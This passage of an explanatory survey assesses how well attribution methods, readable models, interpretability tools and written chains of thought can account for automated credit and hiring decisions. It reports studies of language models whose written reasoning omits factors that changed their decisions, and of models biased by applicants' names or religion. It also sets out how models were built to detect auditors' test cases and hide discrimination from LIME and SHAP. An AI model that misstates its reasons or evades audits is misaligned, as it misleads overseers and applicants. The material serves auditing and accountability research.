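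They trained a neural network on these data. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated for some defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally greater on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and it was severe on news articles, where each word is an input. When the researchers compared each method's 11 most important words, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of them.

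The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because some measure the effect of a tiny change in an input, while SHAP compares the applicant with an average. They disagreed even about logistic regression, where anyone can read the weights. The reasons in a lender's refusal letters would so depend on its choice of software. In 86% of their responses about how they would settle such conflicts, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary habit, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

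*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree. This would make the letters more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Models built to deceive

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) examines whether a dishonest company could hide discrimination from an auditor who uses these methods. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases that often look unlike real people. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish these cases from real ones. Their model decided purely by race or gender when the detector classified a case as real, and by a harmless input otherwise. The table shows how often this deception kept race or gender from ranking first in the explanation.

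| Dataset | Input the model really used | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants scored by COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Crime rates of American communities | Racial composition | 100% | 100% |
| German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to deceive than these figures suggest. The models built to fool it sometimes misclassified real cases as artificial, so they matched the openly discriminatory model on only 75% to 91% of them. When the researchers used two harmless inputs instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% for defendants and 71% for communities.

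The deception depends on a detector that separates artificial cases from real ones, and it failed when the detector could not tell them apart. Auditors can therefore protect themselves by testing models on realistic cases. *SHLIME* (2025) repeats the experiment on the COMPAS data and finds that combining LIME with SHAP helps detect the hidden bias. An outcome test would also have exposed these models at once, because they gave every member of one group the same result. Few companies are likely to build anything so crude, but the experiment is a good reason not to accept a provider's SHAP chart as proof that its model is unbiased.

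### What attribution can't guarantee

These methods can also give misleading results for models that weren't built to fool them. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and its average estimate of default risk is 20%. An applicant who earns €30,000 also gets 20%. Shapley values must add up to the difference between her estimate and the average, so income gets a score of 0, even though earning €5,000 more a year might halve her estimated risk. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases like this, where the only relevant input gets a score of 0, and proposes corrected scores.

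Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show how general the problem is. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and a method called Integrated Gradients both have:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output.
- *Linearity*: if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

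Suppose someone uses such an attribution to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Sensitivity is the test's worst-case chance of detecting one of these behaviours, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly ruling that behaviour out. For any reasonably flexible class of models, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No test based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better result than tossing a coin. The proof works because a flexible model can behave one way near the applicant and any other way far from her. Changing the model's behavior far from her can give her input any attribution without changing how the model responds to small changes in her details.

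Attributions might still work on real models even if they can't be guaranteed to work on every possible model, so the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

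Shapley values can still be useful despite these results, because they describe how an applicant differs from the average, which may be what a lender needs for a list of reasons. But people often use them to predict what would happen if the applicant changed something, and they are a poor guide to that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question first, then running the model on altered inputs.

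Their formula gives the number of random trials needed to detect an effect. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than its input does, and an auditor wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in one input can move the output by 1%. Five trials give a 92% chance of detecting this. If ten inputs can vary together, a chance of over 90% takes about 20,000 trials. Running that many would be easy for a regulator with access to the model, but not for a rejected applicant.

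### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) point out in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two inputs carry much the same information, random choices during training may determine which one the model mainly relies on. For example, if a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data, using income and the ratio of debt to income as inputs, SHAP may rank income first in about half of the versions and the debt ratio first in the rest. The reasons in a refusal letter could then depend on chance.

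They give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ranking every pair). In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. They suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between inputs that the average can't separate. This reduces reversals to below 1%.

The average is useful to a bank that wants to know which facts predict default. It is less useful to an applicant, because only one of the 25 models refused her, and that model may have relied on income. Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated. It seems safer to conclude only that such an audit may be right about the model it examined but out of date as soon as the lender retrains it.

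### Rudin's alternative

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) concludes that people should use interpretable models for such decisions rather than explain black boxes. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model everywhere would be a readable model that could replace it.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs but name the wrong inputs. Suppose an investigator who has never seen Rule B guesses that "the model invites everyone who scores 70 or more". That statement matches Rule B's decision for 800 of the 1,000 applicants, even though Rule B never uses the score. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made a similar mistake when it claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Its analysts had imitated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, but COMPAS may have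 used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Her argument is strongest against explanations meant to imitate a whole model. A narrower statement, such as "this applicant would have had an interview without the gap", can be exactly true without replacing the model. So an auditor with a specific question may not need an interpretable model, but one who doesn't yet know what to ask is better off with a model whose rule they can read.

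The simplest readable model in common use is a scorecard. Here is an invented one for a lender.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 2 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | 1 |
| Gap in employment | 1 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of default | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

An applicant with high debts and a gap has 2 points and a risk of 27%. Without the gap, the risk would be 12%. Each point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7 for every applicant. A reader can therefore see how the lender treats gaps in general, work out any case by hand, and object that a gap shouldn't count as much as heavy debt.

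An additive model, such as the one Caruana's team used for pneumonia patients, replaces the points with curves:

log-odds of default = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₘ(*x*ₘ)

The curve for income, for example, might show that risk falls steeply as income rises to €25,000 and hardly changes above that. Shapley values also work well here because, with independent draws, an input's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is the height of its curve for that applicant minus the curve's average height. The dispute about post hoc explanation is therefore mostly about models whose inputs interact.

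Rudin also has practical objections to opaque models. Calculating a COMPAS score takes more than 130 facts. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their record. The score also ignores how serious the current offence is, and she suspects many judges don't know it is left out. A judge could see the omission immediately on a scorecard.

She blames the continued use of opaque models partly on money, since a company can hardly charge for each prediction if customers can work it out themselves. She argues that simpler tools can do the same job, citing a learned model with only three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, that predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

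### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. For data in tables with meaningful columns, she writes, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it let her team find and correct errors in the data.

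A newer competitor is the tabular foundation model, which learns from huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, before any lender uses it. The lender then gives it past cases together with the new applicant, and it makes a prediction without further training. The rule applicants face therefore depends on the past cases as well as the model file, and a lender that supplies different cases changes the rule without changing the file.

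*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. Two foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest when data or defaults were scarce. But *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost, a widely used method that combines decision trees, outperformed TabPFN-3 on MIMIC, a large collection of intensive-care records, with a score of 0.819 compared to 0.792.

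*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) provides the best recent comparison with readable models. The table shows the average percentage of test cases each method classified correctly in four collections of public datasets.

| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
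| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (combined decision trees) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ (local linear models) | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| EBM (additive model) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against combined decision trees. The additive model nearly matched CatBoost in two collections and was 0.9 and 2.0 points behind in the others. It was 1.4 to 5.1 points behind the foundation model, which would mean 14 to 51 more mistakes for an employer with 1,000 applicants. Logistic regression did much worse than either, so the simplest readable models can make many more mistakes.

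These averages may exaggerate how much accuracy a large lender would lose by using a simpler model. The researchers limited training to 1,600 cases per dataset, and foundation models have their biggest advantage when data are scarce. A fixed benchmark also can't measure any gains from the kind of data correction Rudin describes. But Rudin can't assume that the difference will be negligible in any particular case, so an organisation has to measure it on its own data.

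Researchers are trying to make readable models perform as well as opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) describes an interpretable neural network that beat other readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and came close to opaque ones on most. Eisenberg and colleagues' method, TICL³, was on average 1.1 points behind TabICLv2 and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons.

TICL³ first fits a linear model to the foundation model's predictions for all past cases. For each new person, it uses the foundation model to find up to 400 similar past cases, then fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. The prediction is the sum of the two linear models. Their combined coefficients show exactly how much each input added to the person's score, so the explanation always matches the calculation.

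But the coefficients don't show how an input affected the choice of similar cases. If the method assesses job applicants and gives career gaps a coefficient of 0, a gap could still lower someone's score by causing the method to compare her with less successful people. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a coefficient of 0 does not make the prediction independent of the input. Each applicant also gets her own formula, so a regulator has no single rule to read, and TICL³ explains one decision better than it explains the employer's policy.

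TICL³ also didn't outperform post hoc methods at everything. The researchers tested how well each method identified the inputs that determined the right answer in four artificial tasks, where those inputs were known. On a scale from 0 to 1, TICL³ averaged 0.54, while LIME, applied to the opaque TabICLv2, averaged 0.71. The researchers don't regard this as a direct comparison, because LIME's weights don't produce predictions. The test also measures which inputs matter in the data, and a model may rely on others. Still, it would be wrong to assume that a built-in explanation is always more informative.

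### Many equally good rules

In the hiring example, two other rules are exactly as accurate as Rule A and Rule B.

| Rule | Invited | Right | High scorers with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high score | 500 | 860 | Invite |
| B: no gap | 500 | 860 | Reject |
| High score or no gap | 600 | 860 | Invite |
| High score and no gap | 400 | 860 | Reject |

The statistician Leo Breiman called model multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Researchers now use "Rashomon set" for all the models of a given type whose loss is within a small margin of the best. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), models in such a set can differ greatly in complexity, fairness, which inputs they rely on and how they treat individuals.

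This supports Rudin's case, because a large set of good models may well include a readable one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the set must include a simple model, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why. When outcomes are noisy, as they are for defaults or job performance, no model can predict them very well, and many different models come close to the best possible result. If there are enough of these, some form clusters of similar complex models. If simple models can approximate any complex one closely enough, each cluster contains a simple model that is nearly as accurate as the complex ones.

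The argument depends on that last condition, which can fail if the outcome depends on complicated combinations of inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests checking this roughly by training several very different kinds of model on the same data. If they perform about equally well, a simple model of similar accuracy probably exists, though finding it may still take a lot of computing.

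The same fact makes any single rule look arbitrary. A high scorer whom Rule B rejects because of a gap can object that two of the four equally accurate rules would have invited her, and the employer can't reply that the data required Rule B. Readers of a scorecard may also mistake its weights for facts about the world. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) extends Breiman's warning against drawing such conclusions from a model just because it fits well, and adds that the problem is worse for more flexible models.

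Because the rules are equally accurate, the employer has to justify choosing one over another. For example, it could choose Rule A, without losing accuracy, because penalizing employment gaps disadvantages mothers.

### Where readable models become hard to read

Correlated inputs can make readable models misleading too. Suppose a scorecard includes both employment gaps and years in the current job. One training run might give 2 points for a gap and none for a short time in the job, while another might do the reverse, and their predictions could be almost identical. Someone who sees 0 points for gaps might conclude that the lender doesn't penalise them, even though people returning from a gap would usually be penalised for their short time in the job.

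*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a group of inputs is correlated, attributing a prediction to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions. It proposes giving credit to groups of inputs instead. The journalists who examined Rotterdam's model did something similar when they changed all the language proficiency inputs together. Grouping works best when someone can tell in advance which inputs belong together.

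Size also limits how well people can understand a model. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two. An additive model of Amsterdam's 15 inputs has 15 graphs, which a committee could discuss in an afternoon. With Rotterdam's 315 inputs, there would be 315 graphs and up to 49,455 more for pairs of inputs. Hardly anyone could understand that whole model, even though each graph would be readable. A scorecard with a dozen lines might be nearly as accurate, but someone would have to build it to find out.

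Text and images are harder still, because single words and pixels mean little on their own. A common explanation for images is a saliency map, which highlights the parts that most affected the output. Rudin shows maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and another why it might be a flute. They look almost the same, because they show which parts of the photograph the network used but not how it used them. She believes readable image models are possible, and her group has developed networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of earlier ones. A doctor could then see which past scan the model matched to a new one, but would still have to work out how the two are similar.

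## Can a model's internal workings serve as evidence?

Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 inputs, whereas a large language model takes ordinary text as its input and has billions of learned numbers. Employers use such models to screen résumés. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, note that language models usually do worse than established credit models on numerical tables, but that lenders may want them for reading documents. Investigators can still change a résumé and see whether the answer changes, but text has no fixed list of inputs to vary, and Shapley values for single words reveal little about how a model reads a sentence. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the model's internal calculations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability, and in the reasons the model writes alongside its answer.

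A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. A stack of layers then updates these lists. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and another block transforms each token's list separately. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, so a yes-or-no hiring decision depends on whether "yes" or "no" gets the higher probability. Anyone with the model file can record every activation, but a single activation rarely means anything by itself.

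| Method | What investigators do | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predict a fact, such as a career gap, from the activations | The information is present |
| Steering or erasure | Change the activations and watch the decision | The model uses the information, or could |
| Sparse autoencoder | Break activations down into many labelled features | Certain information is present, even if nobody was looking for it |
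| Circuit discovery | Find the connections that produce a behaviour | How the model uses the information |

### Probes

A probe is a small model that reads one fact from a larger model's activations. To find out whether a hiring model registers career gaps, an investigator would run the hiring model on a few thousand résumés, half of them with gaps, and save the activations from one layer. She would then fit a probe, in this case a logistic regression, to predict from those activations whether a résumé has a gap. If the probe can identify gaps in new résumés, that layer contains the information. Investigators keep probes simple because a powerful one might compute the fact itself instead of reading it from the activations.

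In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) probed version 2 of TabPFN, a foundation model for tables whose third version predicted loan defaults very well. They gave it artificial data that followed the formula *z* = *αx* + *βy* and tried to read *α* and *β* from its activations. Reading these coefficients is close to reading a learned rule, since in a credit model *α* might be the weight on debts.

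The probe failed when the researchers trained it on activations from many separate datasets, each with its own *α* and *β*. It succeeded when they merged the datasets and added an input marking which pair of values applied, but they suspect it was identifying the dataset instead of reading the weights. For *z* = *a*·*b* + *c*, they could read the product *a*·*b* from the middle layers, which suggests the model calculates it on the way to the answer.

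If loan data behave the same way, a regulator couldn't use one probe to measure how much weight each lender's model gives to employment gaps. The formulas were also far simpler than anything in a loan file.

A reliable probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, trained probes to predict whether a language model would follow, ignore or correct an error planted in its reasoning. The probes did much better than guessing, but when they pushed the model's activations along the direction that a probe had found, its behaviour didn't change at any layer or strength they tried. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the behaviour in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.

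### Erasing race and gender from a hiring decision

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the best evidence so far that internal methods can help with models that judge people. Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real résumés for jobs in information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

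They then tried to remove the signal from inside four open models, in four steps:

1. Run the model on a separate set of artificial texts about people from each group, and average the activations for each group at every layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
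4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move each activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far *v* lies along *u*. Suppose the averages are 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so *b* is 3. Activations at 4.5 and 1.8 both move to 3, while their components at right angles to *u* stay the same. Later layers then receive the same value of this signal for every candidate.

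The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from different texts. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, so the edit had not simply broken the models.

Erasing the signal removed most of the gap, which is good evidence that the models had used it. But an ordinary comparison of interview rates had already revealed the gap, and the researchers chose race and gender in advance, so the same steps would not have found a proxy that nobody suspected.

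Karvonen and Marks also couldn't apply the method to the commercial models they tested, such as GPT-4o, because it requires the model file. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main barriers to practical use, along with oversimplified experiments and too few comparisons with other methods. Karvonen and Marks do better than most on the last two, since they used real résumés and compared their method with anti-bias instructions.

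### Differences inside, equal decisions outside

Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, examined a model that passed an outcome test. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with typically Black names and 27.3% of those with typically White names, a difference well within chance. But the model's average activations for the two groups differed, and the difference grew through almost all of its 48 layers.

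The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. In some middle layers, adding forty times the difference turned almost every approval into a refusal. Differences between names from the same group had much less effect. Steering in either direction turned few refusals into approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5, approvals were easier to overturn for Black names than for White names.

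This shows that the model holds information about race that could change its decisions, but not that it does so in normal use, when the signal isn't multiplied by forty. A loan officer who notices an applicant's race has not discriminated unless it affects the decision, and the same standard seems right for a model. Still, the result is a reason to test more widely, because the models in the hiring study also looked fair until they were tested with more realistic prompts.

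In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a similar mismatch in three small models. They derived an "expertise" direction by comparing sentences from self-described experts with those from beginners. In a hiring task, demographic groups differed along this direction but not significantly in their hiring rates.

Llama-3-8B normally accepted 95.3% of candidates, but steering it along the expertise direction towards "beginner" reduced this to 41.2%. Yet the candidates it rejected without steering often scored higher on expertise than those it accepted. Steering along a direction can therefore change a model's decisions even if the model does not usually base them on that direction, so an auditor who reported only the steering result could give the wrong reason for a rejection.

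### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering require investigators to choose what to look for. A sparse autoencoder reduces this need by producing a long list of candidates. It is a second network trained on activations from one layer of the main model. It converts each list of activations into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original list from the few that are not. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the use of many features at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "mentions of parental leave".

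A feature's label is an interpretation, and it supports only the claim that the information is present in the model. To show that the model uses that information, someone has to switch the feature off and see whether the model's decisions change.

Failing to find a feature for some piece of information is also weak evidence that the model lacks it. Tripathy and Buckmann searched autoencoders with about 16,000 features for ones that varied with the applicant's race, after allowing for credit score, income and other details. The features they found were not about race, even though steering had shown that the model held information about it. That information may have been spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

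In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) tested whether seeing a model's most important features helps someone detect a problem in its training. They trained one model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments without them. A judge saw a comment and up to five of these features, and had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic comments.

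The researchers first calculated how much an ideal judge could gain from the available information:

Δ = *R*(with the information) − *R*(without it)

where *R* is the best accuracy anyone could expect to achieve. Three features were enough for about 96% of the possible gain, and more added almost nothing. Then they measured how much the judges' accuracy actually rose. One or two features didn't help at all, three raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, and five raised it by 4.

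So the features contained nearly all the useful evidence, but the judges made little use of it. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, simulated the judges, so the experiment is better evidence about what the features contain than about how a human auditor would do.

### Circuits

Circuit discovery aims at the most ambitious claim, which is how a model produces a behaviour. A circuit is a small part of the model's network that supposedly does the work. Investigators typically find one as follows:

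1. Choose a narrow behaviour and write prompts that show it. In a standard task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary".
2. Write altered prompts, for example with other names.
3. For each connection between the model's components, measure or estimate how much the answer changes if the signal from the original prompt is replaced with another, such as the one from the altered prompt.
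4. Keep the connections that matter most, and check how well they reproduce the behaviour without the rest.

For a hiring model, a circuit might consist of attention heads that compare the dates of successive jobs and a later block that lowers the probability of "yes" when the dates are far apart. This would be much closer to a learned rule than anything a probe can provide. But each step in finding a circuit involves choices, and two careful analysts may choose differently.

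### The same model, thousands of analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how much those choices matter. (The paper on SHAP with a similar title is a different study.) Mahale used the task with Mary and John and GPT-2 small, an early language model with 32,491 connections between its components. He examined seven choices that analysts have to make, using only options that appeared in published software or research. He fixed his analysis plan before running the main experiment.

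The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven methods for ranking connections crashed in the software, which left 15,840. Of these, 8,279 yielded no circuit that met the required threshold. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a short claim of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the AI Act. Each claim gave the part of the model where the behaviour mainly arises (early, middle or late layers) and whether few or many components take part.

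The main result is the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements:

*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Here *N* is the number of analyses, *n* is the number that produced a given statement, and the sum runs over the different statements. If two of four analyses answer "early", one "middle" and one "late", only one of the six pairs agrees, so *F* is 5/6.

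Across the 7,561 analyses, *F* was 73.2%. The most common conclusion (41.1% of analyses) was that the behaviour arises in the early layers and involves many components. The second most common (28.5%) was that it arises in the late layers and involves few. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of how the same model does the same task.

Requiring every analyst to make the same choice on one point would help less than one might hope.

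| Choice | What the analyst decides | Flip rate if all choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | How to score a circuit | 59.4% |
| Ablation | What to put in place of a removed signal | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | How to rank the connections | 70.2% |
| Threshold | Where to cut off the ranking | 70.7% |
| Corruption | How to alter the prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | Which wording to use | 72.3% |
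| Seed | Which prompts to sample | 73.1% |

Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell sharply, to 27.1%. More than a quarter of the pairs still differed on which layers were responsible.

The data don't support the defence that the analysts had found the same mechanism and described it in different words. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and two circuits were hardly more likely than chance to succeed on the same examples. Still, the circuits weren't meaningless, since 27.5% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections of the same size.

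Mahale proposes that a provider should file a claim only if a large majority of defensible analyses support it. His most lenient threshold is 80%, but the most common statement had 41.1% support. He also tested statements designed for people affected by a decision, which start with the part of the input that mattered. Even the simplest version, with only two possible answers, reached 72.9%.

### Does this apply to models that judge people?

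GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and completing a sentence with a name is not much like assessing a career. Mahale doesn't claim that his figures hold for larger models. He had planned to repeat the study on a second small model but had not yet done so. Analysts have more places to disagree in a larger model, though a strong effect might also be easier to find. The sample also overrepresents one scoring metric, which accounted for 52% of the claims instead of the intended 25% because it almost always produced a circuit and the others often didn't.

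The statements also differ from the kind needed for accountability. No rejected applicant needs to know whether the early or late layers were responsible, and the AI Act doesn't require this. A claim such as "a career gap lowers the chance of an interview" might be far more stable, and anyone can check it by changing the résumé. The study doesn't undermine Karvonen and Marks's erasure of race and gender either, because they judged their method by its effect on decisions.

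Still, this is one of the simplest and most studied tasks in the field, and analysts using the same software couldn't agree on a rough description. Accepting a single circuit as an account of how a much larger model rejects applicants would be rash. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) points out that regulations call for transparency without prescribing a method. A provider could therefore run several analyses and file the one it liked best, unless it had to report the results of the others.

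In March 2026, five months before these results, Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, had proposed keeping only what survives different settings. His method maps the connections that contribute to an answer, then prunes the map in several ways. Each connection *e* gets a stability score:

*s*(*e*) = number of settings that keep *e* / number of settings

The analyst reports only connections with a score of 1. The settings must not simply range from lenient to strict, because the strictest setting would then determine the result. Parekh made some settings strict about components and lenient about connections, and others the reverse.

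He tested nine settings on two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using short factual prompts. The stable core had about one-fortieth as many connections as the full set kept by at least one setting, but it accounted for 81% of the estimated influence in one model and 89% in the other. In a causal test, he replaced the core's activations with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far as replacing every component kept by at least one setting. Replacing the same number of random components moved it 20% as far.

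The core is therefore more than an artefact of one threshold. But Parekh varied only thresholds, and in Mahale's experiment, fixing the threshold reduced the flip rate by just 2.5 points. An analyst could vary all seven choices and file only what remained. Mahale's circuits overlapped so little that this might be almost nothing, although a report of "no stable explanation" would also be useful to a regulator.

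### Can a model's written reasons stand as its reasons?

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This text is another output of the model and may not match the process that produced the decision, even though an employer can easily save it and it resembles the justification that a forum would ask for.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of reasoning. Reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if changing it would change the answer, and complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Completeness probably matters most to a rejected applicant, because she can't contest a reason that was left out.

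In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models gave complete written reasoning when they decided on job, loan and university applications. Another language model read some of the applications and suggested facts that might influence a decision. It then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one such fact, and the researchers compared the decisions on the two versions. They reported a fact if it had a statistically significant effect and the written reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

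In one test, researchers added a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in its reasoning for only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Either explanation would have looked reasonable to someone who saw only one version.

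The method also found factors that few auditors would have thought to check. Two models favoured formally written loan applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points without mentioning the tone. This partly answers the worry about unsuspected proxies, though the method can test only factors that the other language model suggests. Most effects were between 2 and 6 points, and some of the factors may be legitimate. When the researchers gave a model hidden biases, the method found 85% of them.

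Other studies of hiring have found similar results. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of models whose interview rates differed by race or gender and found no mention of either. Their search included Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the demographic signal. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), changing only the name shifted the salary offered by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. The change had no clear effect on how warm or assertive the written rationale was.

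Models differ widely in how often their stated reasoning acknowledges what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an answer suggested by the user. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier work had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures are rough, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. They also come from exam questions and may not hold when models judge people.

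Using a keyword search, Young also found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in the reasoning before the answer, but in only 28.6% in the final answer. An employer that logs only the final answer may therefore discard the most revealing part of the output.

How much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning also seems to vary with the difficulty of the task. Jia and Mu changed a number in a model's reasoning and made it continue from there. On school arithmetic, the error led to a wrong answer in about 4% of cases, so the model mostly reached the right answer regardless of what it had written. On harder arithmetic, the figure was 64.5%. Karvonen and Marks suspect that models screening résumés can easily produce a plausible justification without needing it to decide. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that most models' step-by-step reasoning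 stayed much the same when they gave opposite answers to the same question.

Written reasons still belong in a decision log, as a record of what the model wrote. An auditor can check them against the application, as *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) does for hiring systems. This check can catch a false statement that a candidate lacks a degree listed on the résumé. For agents that act in many steps, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that compliance will depend more on reconstructing inputs, actions and approvals than on written reasons.

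An American lender that copied a model's written reasons into a refusal letter would be taking a legal risk, because Regulation B requires the actual reasons for the refusal, and the model's written reasons may be different. Before sending the letter, the lender could test each stated reason by changing the relevant detail in the application and running the model again. For example, if the model wrote that the applicant's debts were too high, lowering them should make approval more likely. This test would show whether the stated reasons affected the decision, but the letter would still omit any reason the model hadn't mentioned.

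## Could process records or outcome tests suffice instead?

Because learned rules are hard to extract reliably, some writers look for ways to hold organisations accountable without reading the rules. An organisation can keep good records of how people built and used a model, prove that it applied the same model to everyone, or test the results.

### Reviewing the process

English courts have long supervised officials without being able to inspect their minds. In judicial review, a judge mostly examines how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. Officials must consider all the relevant information and ignore the rest. They must not delegate the whole decision or even appear biased. They have no general duty to give reasons.

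Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) build on this approach in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*. They call a system in a public body or company reviewable if its records let outsiders assess the whole process around it. They divide that process into four stages, shown here with examples from the employer that selects applicants for interview.

| Stage | Steps | A useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing impact, procurement | What the employer counts as good performance, and why |
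| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Who included career gaps, and for what reason |
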